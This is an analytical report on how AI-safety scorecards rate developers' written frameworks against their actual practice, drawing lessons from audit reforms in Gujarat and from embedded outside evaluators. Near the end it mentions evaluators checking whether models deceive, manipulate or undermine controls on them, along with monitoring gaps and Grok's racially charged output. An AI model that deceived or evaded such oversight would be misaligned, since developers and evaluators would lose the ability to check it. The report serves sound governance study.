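Copying would still have some drawbacks for a company. To describe a risk officer without lying, it would have to appoint one, though it could give the title to someone with other duties and no power to stop a release. SaferAI's scoring encourages companies to write "will", but the threat of a fine under California's SB 53 gives large developers a reason to write "may".

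Companies may find it easier to write an ambitious framework when they are under less pressure to carry it out. Stelling and colleagues found that on 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five they treat as leaders in AI capability. They suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from the others, or that the others can promise more because fewer people will hold them to it.

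The Emirati company G42 came third in SaferAI's ratings with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. A footnote in the study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Its advice may well have improved the framework, but a company that gets help from its rater also has a good chance of learning what the rater wants to read.

A company's score for its documents can differ sharply from its score on a broader assessment. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in SaferAI's study, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorecard measures. Meta's framework contained more explicitly worded commitments than Google DeepMind's, for example on analysing how a model could lead to a catastrophe.

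Readers can easily mistake a rating of a company's written framework for a rating of its practices. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings. The article explained that SaferAI had reviewed the companies' frameworks, but the headline was about their practices. SaferAI's own scale can also give this impression, because it describes a 75% score with the phrase "Implementation appears thorough", although the researchers assessed only the text of the frameworks.

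### Why raters score documents anyway

A written promise gives outsiders something to check later. If a company states how much risk it will accept, anyone can notice when a new version of the document raises the limit. Without a stated limit, the company can relax its standards without outsiders knowing. A promise also makes it harder for rivals to argue that such a promise is impractical.

Frameworks have advantages over other evidence too. Stelling and colleagues point out that a framework commits a company to continuing a practice, while a research paper may describe something the company did only once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown dangers in 2022, but readers of that work cannot tell whether the company still does it. SaferAI's first round, in 2024, considered everything a company had published. The researchers later considered only frameworks, partly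 because the broader approach could favour large companies that publish a lot.

Outsiders also have little evidence besides documents. The Future of Life Institute finds it hard to distinguish a company that does poor work from one that discloses poorly. Neither a missing document nor a detailed one proves what a company does in practice. This is especially a problem when comparing countries, because Chinese developers face binding rules and government standards in areas where American ones mostly make voluntary promises. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, so that they would not automatically treat a lack of voluntary policies as a lack of care.

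Promises can in principle be checked later, but current frameworks make this difficult. All 12 companies scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept in terms that outsiders could verify, and they typically relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues conclude that today's frameworks are more useful for helping companies develop their own methods than for holding them to account. Without independent audits, outsiders also can't tell whether a company with a more detailed framework is actually more careful.

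### Checklists and expert judgment

Fixed criteria are easier to target than a reviewer's judgment. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, SaferAI published a score, the relevant passages, its reasons and suggested improvements. This is as useful to a company that only wants a higher score as to one that wants to manage risk better, because SaferAI has already identified where each company falls short.

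A company can read the AI Safety Index's indicators, but it cannot work out how much a new policy will add to its grade. Reviewers can also discount a document they don't believe, as they did with Meta's whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute reports that the policy scored reasonably well for quality, but reviewers marked Meta down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways, which a checklist applied only to the policy's text would have missed.

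However, outsiders cannot easily reproduce the result. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, and it acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments and that letting them choose weights makes the grading somewhat less consistent. Reviewers can also draw different conclusions from the same lack of evidence. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation against whistleblowers had been reported.

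Small differences in the overall scores therefore mean little. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given Alibaba Cloud a C instead of a C-, its overall score would have risen by 0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.013, enough to put it ahead of Z.ai.

SaferAI's scores also involve judgment, and Stelling and colleagues admit that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. But anyone who disagrees can look up the passage and the reasons for the score.

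## Have AI developers changed their documents more than their practice?

AI developers have published far more about safety since 2023, but outsiders have much less evidence that the companies work differently. Few known cases involve a company adopting a policy and then ignoring it. More often, a company has openly weakened a promise or left outsiders unable to tell whether it kept one. The best evidence of change in practice concerns outside testing and the information companies disclose.

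For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers responsible for AI ethics and found that policies, practices and outcomes were decoupled from one another. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches. They could not easily express their goals in the metrics their managers used, and they lost useful contacts whenever the company reorganized its teams. The interviews took place before most of today's safety frameworks existed, so they cannot show how companies carry out their current policies.

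### Whistleblowing policies and records

Three of the four governance indicators in the AI Safety Index concern whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute scores the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy separately from how the company has treated employees who speak up. To score the policy, it rates 29 features, such as anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, from 0 to 10.

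| Company | Full policy public by June 2026 | Policy quality (out of 10) | Governance grade, Winter 2025 | Governance grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 5.7 | B- | B |
| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | C- | C- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | C+ | C |
| Meta | No | 4.7 | D | D+ |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.5 | D+ | D- |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 | Not rated | F |
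| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | D | F |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | D | F |

OpenAI published its policy first. A copy dates from October 2024, two months before the first edition of the Index, so the Index cannot have prompted it. A likelier cause is the public dispute earlier that year over agreements that stopped departing employees from criticizing the company.

Anthropic's timing is more consistent with the rater having influenced it. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon, and the published version is dated February 2026. But California's SB 53 took effect between those dates, and it requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. The EU's Code of Practice also gives publishing the policy on the company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture. The dates alone cannot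 show which of these mattered.

The same December edition advised Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to establish and publicize a policy, and by June 2026 none of them had. Meta told the institute that it was developing a new procedure for reporting AI risks. Meta says the procedure will cover any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is almost the exact wording of the California law. Meta's lawyers therefore probably consulted the statute, whether or not the scorecard also influenced them.

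The policies cover how to make a report in more detail than what happens afterwards. The four companies with the best policies scored 6 to 8 for their reporting channels but 2 to 6 for their investigations. No company earned any points for monitoring retaliation after a case closes or for measuring whether its system works. A company can also score zero because it has not disclosed what it does.

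Reviewers found that the track records of Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not match their policies. They objected to Meta enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and each breach could cost her $50,000. Meta says she broke an agreement she signed when she left. Its treatment of her may well discourage other employees from speaking, but it does not clearly break a Meta policy. Meta scored 0 on whether it exempts safety concerns from such agreements, so it had never promised the protection its critics wanted.

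OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination. An engineer at Google DeepMind claims that he lost his job for protesting against the company's military work for Israel. Google denies his claim. The institute also cites a case in which a London judge dismissed a Google sales employee's claim that the company had punished her for reporting a manager. None of these disputes clearly shows a company punishing an employee for using its policy to report a dangerous model.

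Alibaba has come closest to breaking a promise. Its code of ethics forbids retaliation, but in 2021 it dismissed an employee who had accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. She had gone public after the company ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba, which had already fired the manager, said she had spread false information. The case did not involve AI, but it might still discourage engineers at Alibaba Cloud from reporting problems.

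### Pledges to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some commitment to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds. By mid-2026 each had weakened or dropped its commitment, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had also retreated.

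The companies' main stated reason is competition. They argue that if one developer stops, a rival, perhaps a less careful one, may build the dangerous model anyway. The reviewers replied that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom, because each company can wait for the others. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on the same verifiable terms. Neither company offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause, so the endorsements commit them to very little.

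Openly weakening a promise is different from decoupling. If the drinks maker replaces a promise to cut its water use by a tenth with a promise to consider cutting it if its rivals do, readers will not expect a cut. The company has brought its document closer to what it is prepared to do. The public may be less safe, but it is better informed than if the company had kept the old promise and planned to ignore it. The evidence does not show whether the four developers would have paused under the old wording.

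SaferAI's scorecard grades text and rewards firm wording, so a developer that honestly rewrites its pledge will probably lose credit. One that leaves the pledge unchanged but disregards it loses nothing until someone finds out. A rater that penalizes only the rewrite therefore gives companies a reason to retain promises they do not mean to keep.

The AI Safety Index did not punish the rewrites consistently. The grades below compare the same eight companies in its last two editions.

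| Company | Overall score, Winter 2025 | Overall score, Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ to B- | B to C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ to C+ | B to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ to C | C+ to C+ |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ to C- | D to D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- to D- | D+ to F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F to D- | D to F |
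| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ to D | D to D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F to F | D to F |

Of the four companies that weakened their pledges, only Google DeepMind received a lower grade for its framework. Anthropic's grade rose, even though one reviewer thought its retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Reviewers praised Anthropic's document as more detailed than its rivals', including its outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures. A detailed framework can apparently earn a higher grade even after the company weakens its central pledge.

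The comparison is rough. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, before both editions, so the earlier grade may already reflect the change. The average overall score of the eight companies fell from 1.56 to 1.39, and only Meta's score rose, but some of the fall could come from changes in the grading. Between editions, two of the eight reviewers left and one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

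### xAI's documents

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the model card it had promised, which is the document where a developer reports how it tested a model. It published one the following month. Unlike the rewritten pledges, this was a promise not kept on time, and people were already using the model while they waited for the test results.

xAI also left thresholds out of its final safety framework that had appeared in an earlier draft. That is open weakening, since anyone could compare the two versions. The final framework did contain some numerical thresholds, but reviewers in both editions of the Index noticed that it did not say what would happen if a model crossed one. The company could follow such a document to the letter and still release a dangerous model.

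xAI was much less open about a change to its legal form. It became a benefit corporation in April 2023, which gave it a stated purpose beyond profit. It quietly gave up that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, but kept describing itself in court as a benefit corporation for another year.

### Limits on military use

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also dropped bans on military uses of their models. Again, the companies changed their policies rather than secretly breaking them.

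Anthropic's limits on the use of its model are a rare case of a policy tested under pressure. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It kept the limits even though it lost the contract, so the policy affected its practice as well as its documents.

But a company can enforce a limit only if it knows how customers use its model. In June 2026, an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive about the model's possible role in a strike on an Iranian school that reportedly killed around 120 children. The executive said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. Reviewers criticized Anthropic's military work partly because of the model's reported link to the strike. If the link is real, the company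 followed its rule but the rule did not prevent the harm, which would be a gap between means and ends.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 companies had done what they said. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the original text. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each indicator. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the team discussed the rest.

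The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files that anyone would need to steal in order to run a model themselves. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17%. (The study gives 22.9% in one place, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it reports.)

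Some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that members shared information about risks there. The average score for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that made no images, video or audio passed automatically. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

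Companies lost no points for conduct that contradicted a promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Wang and colleagues chose this rule because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter one. It is unclear, for instance, what a company would have to do to have "advanced privacy".

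Companies may therefore have kept more of their promises than a score of 53% suggests, because only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. A point shows that the company documented a relevant step, but it might have taken that step without any promise. The study is good evidence that the public could not check the commitments, but it does not establish how many companies failed to act on them.

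### Three editions of a transparency index

If a rater asks only for information, a company that publishes it has done what the rater wants. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aimed to encourage developers to share more about how they build and distribute foundation models, the large, general-purpose models of the kind behind ChatGPT. The index awards one point for each of 100 items, such as the size of the training data or the energy used in training.

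| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' own search |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all 14 companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 |

The rise in 2024 reflects real disclosure. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include unpublished information. On average, companies released new information on 16.6 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training.

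The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, made others stricter, and added companies that had little history of disclosure. Most of the companies in both editions also scored lower, with Amazon down 2 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, but the stricter indicators could explain part of that. A few losses were plainly real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies willing to submit a report also fell from 14 to 7. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another did not consider itself an AI developer.

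Companies could still improve their scores after seeing a draft. They clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.7 points between the draft and the final version. Without this exchange, the average would have been about 31. ESG raters' drafts give companies a similar opportunity, but here much of the gain came from companies making more information available to the public.

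The best example concerns model weights. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their weights. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 disclosed their security measures, and they attribute part of the improvement to new disclosures that companies made for the index. The two studies cover different companies and use somewhat different questions, but this is still unusually direct evidence that a scorecard led AI developers to publish something. It doesn't show whether any of them made the weights harder to steal.

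### Does the index reward real openness?

Some researchers who release open models rejected the index as soon as it appeared. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and Biderman (2023) argued that the index mostly measured how thoroughly a company had documented a commercial product. Lambert defines transparency as "openness in good faith". For researchers, that mainly means releasing the model, its data and the methods for testing it, so that others can check the work.

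Some of these critics belong to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that also published the critique. Their main example was BLOOM-Z, an openly released research model that lost points because its developers had not stated their policies on user data, though they collected none. By the critics' own count, it deserved 85%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48% overall and earned half the points for basic facts and methods, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. The critics consider access to a model's weights and training data fundamental, but calculated that it earned only 3 of the 100 points.

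The critics also predicted that companies would hire staff to write documents for each indicator. In 2023, at least one company had earned the point on 82 of the 100 indicators, so a developer could in principle score 82 by copying a rival that had earned each point. Similarly, a company could triple its SaferAI score by copying rivals' frameworks.

The critics had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, so they were not neutral. They also had to correct their first version, which overlooked a point for full access to a model. The index's researchers answered that releasing weights helped a developer on several indicators. The critics replied that GPT-4 had earned all but one of those points even though its weights were not released.

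The 2025 edition deals with some of these complaints. A company no longer gets credit for saying that its model is capable of "text generation", and it must release the code and prompts for a test for the test to count as reproducible. Only IBM did this for its risk tests. But releasing a model's weights still directly earns only one point, and Writer, which keeps its weights closed, scored 72, far above Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which release theirs. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral made a related complaint that the AI Safety Index penalizes open models, whose users can inspect them and add their own safeguards.

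The critics are right that a high score for documentation does not let anyone reproduce a model. But some of the documents contain facts that outsiders could hardly have found themselves. IBM, for example, disclosed the cost of building its model, about $10 million, and how it divided the money, which nobody could have learned from open weights. The two sides want transparency for different purposes, and a single total score cannot serve both well.

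### Outside testing

Outside testing is better evidence of changed practice than a new policy, because the developer has to give outsiders access to a model and risk an unwelcome result. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that more companies were testing for severe risks, internally and with outside testers. By summer 2026, Meta had expanded both kinds of testing, and reviewers praised OpenAI for the variety of its outside testers. Some developers have since let outside evaluators work inside the company.

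The number of outside testers doesn't show how limited their tests are. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers could publish freely. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its employees' use of a model. It said that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, so employees would already have been using any model that was dangerous even inside the company.

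Testing can also lapse without any change in a company's written policy. Z.ai won praise in 2025 for letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, but it commissioned no outside tests before releasing its next rated model, and its grade for risk assessment fell from D+ to F. None of the nine companies ran uplift trials in 2026, and Anthropic's assessment had already lacked them in 2025. The companies' frameworks grew longer over the same months, so a reader who followed only those would have expected testing to increase.

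### Laws, customers and scorecards

Legal deadlines probably explain more of the new documents than scorecards do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The content of the frameworks also supports this explanation. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, and Wan and colleagues observe that the EU's Code of Practice names the same risk.

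The law has had less visible effect on openness. Companies that signed the EU code scored 11 points higher on the 2025 transparency index than those that did not, but the code appeared midway through the research and no penalties yet applied. Wan and colleagues doubt that the code influenced the scores. Companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign.

Customers also affect how much developers disclose. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask what went into it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how far each company chooses to prioritize it, not on industry-wide incentives. Large differences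 between similar companies support that view, though they do not explain why IBM chose differently from Google.

Most of the evidence that the scorecards themselves influence companies comes from the people who make them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and he took the number of replies as a sign that companies care. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, had announced five replies as a win for transparency. Five companies also replied in 2026, out of nine instead of eight, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out. The replies do contain new facts, such as the details of Google's whistleblowing policy, and companies had no obvious reason to write them except that the rater asked.

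Wan and colleagues scored five large developers from the Frontier Model Forum, and all five landed in the middle of the transparency index. This could mean that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one, though that is only a guess from one year's results.

No study isolates the effect of scorecards on AI developers. Researchers who studied environmental ratings could track companies before and after their first rating and compare them with unrated companies. But there are few leading AI developers, raters cover nearly all of them, and most became subject to the same laws within a year or two.

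System prompts allow one small comparison, because the EU code asks signatories to give their prompts to the regulator but not to publish them, while the AI Safety Index gives credit for publication. Anthropic began publishing its prompts in August 2024, before the Index existed. xAI began in 2025, after an unauthorized change led its Grok model to make racially charged statements. It promised regular updates, but by June 2026 it had posted none since December. The other seven companies publish no system prompts.

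## What makes a scorecard harder to satisfy on paper?

The best-tested remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. In an experiment with factories in India, this change and surprise checks on the auditors together cut false reports by about 80%, and the dirtiest factories then polluted less. Raters can also change what their scores reward, which costs less but has weaker evidence. Some AI developers now let outside evaluators work in their offices, but the developers largely set the terms.

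### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measures its pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. As safeguards, the rules require audit teams to have technical degrees and get a new certificate every two years, and they bar an audit firm from serving a plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who files a false report can lose the certificate.

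*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the safeguards had not made the reports reliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than taking the measurements would cost. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

In 2009 and 2010, the researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fixed fee, about $900, was enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the fee to accuracy, paying the most accurate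 half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants still under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

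Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system still placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the cuts came from plants far above the limit.

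Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded 10 times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because the costs include what plants spent on pollution-control equipment but not what they spent running it.

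### What raters could copy

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. Pay may have, because auditors' pollution readings jumped just when the accuracy bonus began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor whose work was never checked could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings. Even if the work were checked, an auditor who was not randomly assigned would still want a reputation for leniency to attract the next client.

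Repeat checks are probably the easiest part for a rater to copy, because only a small share of readings needs to be repeated. If each reading has an independent one in five chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check. A rater of AI developers could pay a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the safety tests that companies report, if the companies allowed access to the models.

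Random assignment would be harder because few organizations can evaluate the most advanced models, and each needs time to learn how a company works. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. AI developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign each of them an evaluator for perhaps three years. An evaluator might still be lenient with a company in the hope of getting a job there, but the company could no longer reward a favorable report with another contract.

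Raters also lack the regulator's power to cut off a plant's utilities, which happened to about 10% of the plants at least once in the year before the experiment. A nonprofit can only embarrass a company with a bad grade. Companies can also avoid a rater's questions. Even in Gujarat, where failing to submit an audit was punishable by closure, around 30% of plants submitted none in a given year.

Research on voluntary promises also suggests that enforcement matters. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act that had committed to regulating themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because a company that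 promises under threat mainly wants the threat to go away. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to do the right thing but cannot replace enforcement.

Their study was not an experiment, and regulators may have watched some facilities more closely for reasons that also affected how well those facilities complied. But customers seem to influence compliance too. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified companies in China chose how fully to comply with a standard based partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. A scorecard is therefore likely to achieve more if regulators or large customers act on it. On its own, it is least likely to reform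 the worst companies.

### Changing what the score rewards

A rater can also redesign the score, which requires no access to any company. The evidence for this is less direct than that from Gujarat, and each change has a drawback.

Giving more weight to performance indicators reduces the reward for paperwork, but results are noisy. Suppose a careless AI developer has a 40% chance of a serious incident in any year, and a careful one has a 20% chance. The careful developer will look better in 32% of years (0.8 × 0.4), worse in 12% (0.2 × 0.6), and the same in the rest. Combining several years of results would help, but by then a developer may have replaced its models and most of its safety team. A rater can get a steadier measure by checking work that should happen with every release, such as whether the company finished its tests for dangerous capabilities before staff began using the model.

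Counting incidents can also penalize honest developers, because one that looks for failures and publishes them will seem worse than one that doesn't look. The AI Safety Index partly allows for this. According to the Future of Life Institute, the index's new incident indicator assesses how a company handles harms that its systems cause or allegedly cause, so a good response can earn credit.

A rater could score policy and record separately with almost no extra work. If one developer scores 90 for its documents and 30 for its record, and another scores 60 for each, their averages are identical, but a customer choosing between them would want to know the difference. The AI Safety Index already separates policy from record on whistleblowing, but then combines them in a single governance grade.

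Many companies would have no record to score. Giving them zero would be unfair to new companies, and leaving the item out would reward secretive ones. A rater could print "no evidence" and show how much of the total is missing. Some readers would still average the two scores, since a single number is easier to put in a headline or a contract.

Deductions for broken commitments would make empty promises risky. They would also make companies promise less. Suppose a rater gives a company 1 point for each promise it keeps and deducts k points for each one it breaks. If the company has a chance p of keeping a promise, its expected gain from making it is:

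p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With a deduction of 1 point, a promise is worth making if the company is more than 50% likely to keep it, and with a deduction of 3 points, the threshold is 75%. The larger deduction deters more bluffing, but it also deters a sincere company from setting a difficult target that it has a 60% chance of meeting.

The deduction should also depend on how the company breaks the promise. A developer that announces in advance that it is dropping a commitment and explains why should lose less than one that breaks the commitment and hides it. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to tell a reasonable revision from a weaker commitment when companies publish no log of changes or reasons for them. A rater could give credit for such a log, although companies would then have one more document to write.

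Changing a scorecard's criteria between rounds makes it harder for companies to prepare, but it also makes results harder to compare from year to year. The AI Safety Index kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two. The Foundation Model Transparency Index changed nearly all of its indicators in 2025, which is partly why its lower average that year is hard to interpret. Companies can also respond to new criteria with paperwork, as happened when Sustainalytics and Refinitiv changed theirs.

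As a compromise, the rater could keep a fixed core of indicators and choose a few others at random each year for close inspection. Companies would know the full list but not which items the rater would pick. If the drinks maker knew that the rater might ask for one plant's meter readings from the past twelve months, it could not wait for the request before buying the meters. This would work only for items that take time to fix, unlike a missing policy, which a lawyer can write in a week.

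### Evaluators inside AI companies

Even a well-designed scorecard depends on someone seeing what happens inside a company. Outside evaluators have often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch dangers that arise while employees are using the model internally. Such testing also reveals little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo, a testing organization, has an interest in the argument because it hopes to do more evaluation inside companies, but a test of a finished model cannot show whether anyone in the company responds to warnings.

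In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and share their conclusions. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

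A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the terms under which METR can publish. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

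OpenAI announced a more limited programme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. They may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the narrower question of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

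OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge, and hopes it will lead to something broader. After only two months, the shortfall could still be an honest delay.

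Anthropic wants evaluators who own none of its shares and don't depend on it financially, and OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The AI Safety Index's latest survey also includes questions about companies' financial ties to evaluators. A fee doesn't necessarily make an evaluator less truthful. Auditors in Gujarat were paid too, and they were more truthful when the plant could not choose them or withhold the money. AI developers, however, still choose their own evaluators.

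### What access has revealed

Outsiders can learn more about a company's safeguards when they see evidence the public doesn't, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that a rater with only the published report could not have seen, and they made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

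An earlier review examined Anthropic's claim that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. On a checklist, the company would get credit for publishing a risk assessment, whereas a reviewer can ask whether a survey of 16 employees is enough to support it. The review seems to have had some influence, since METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public report as the two had discussed. That is still a change to a document, although it may have made the document more accurate.

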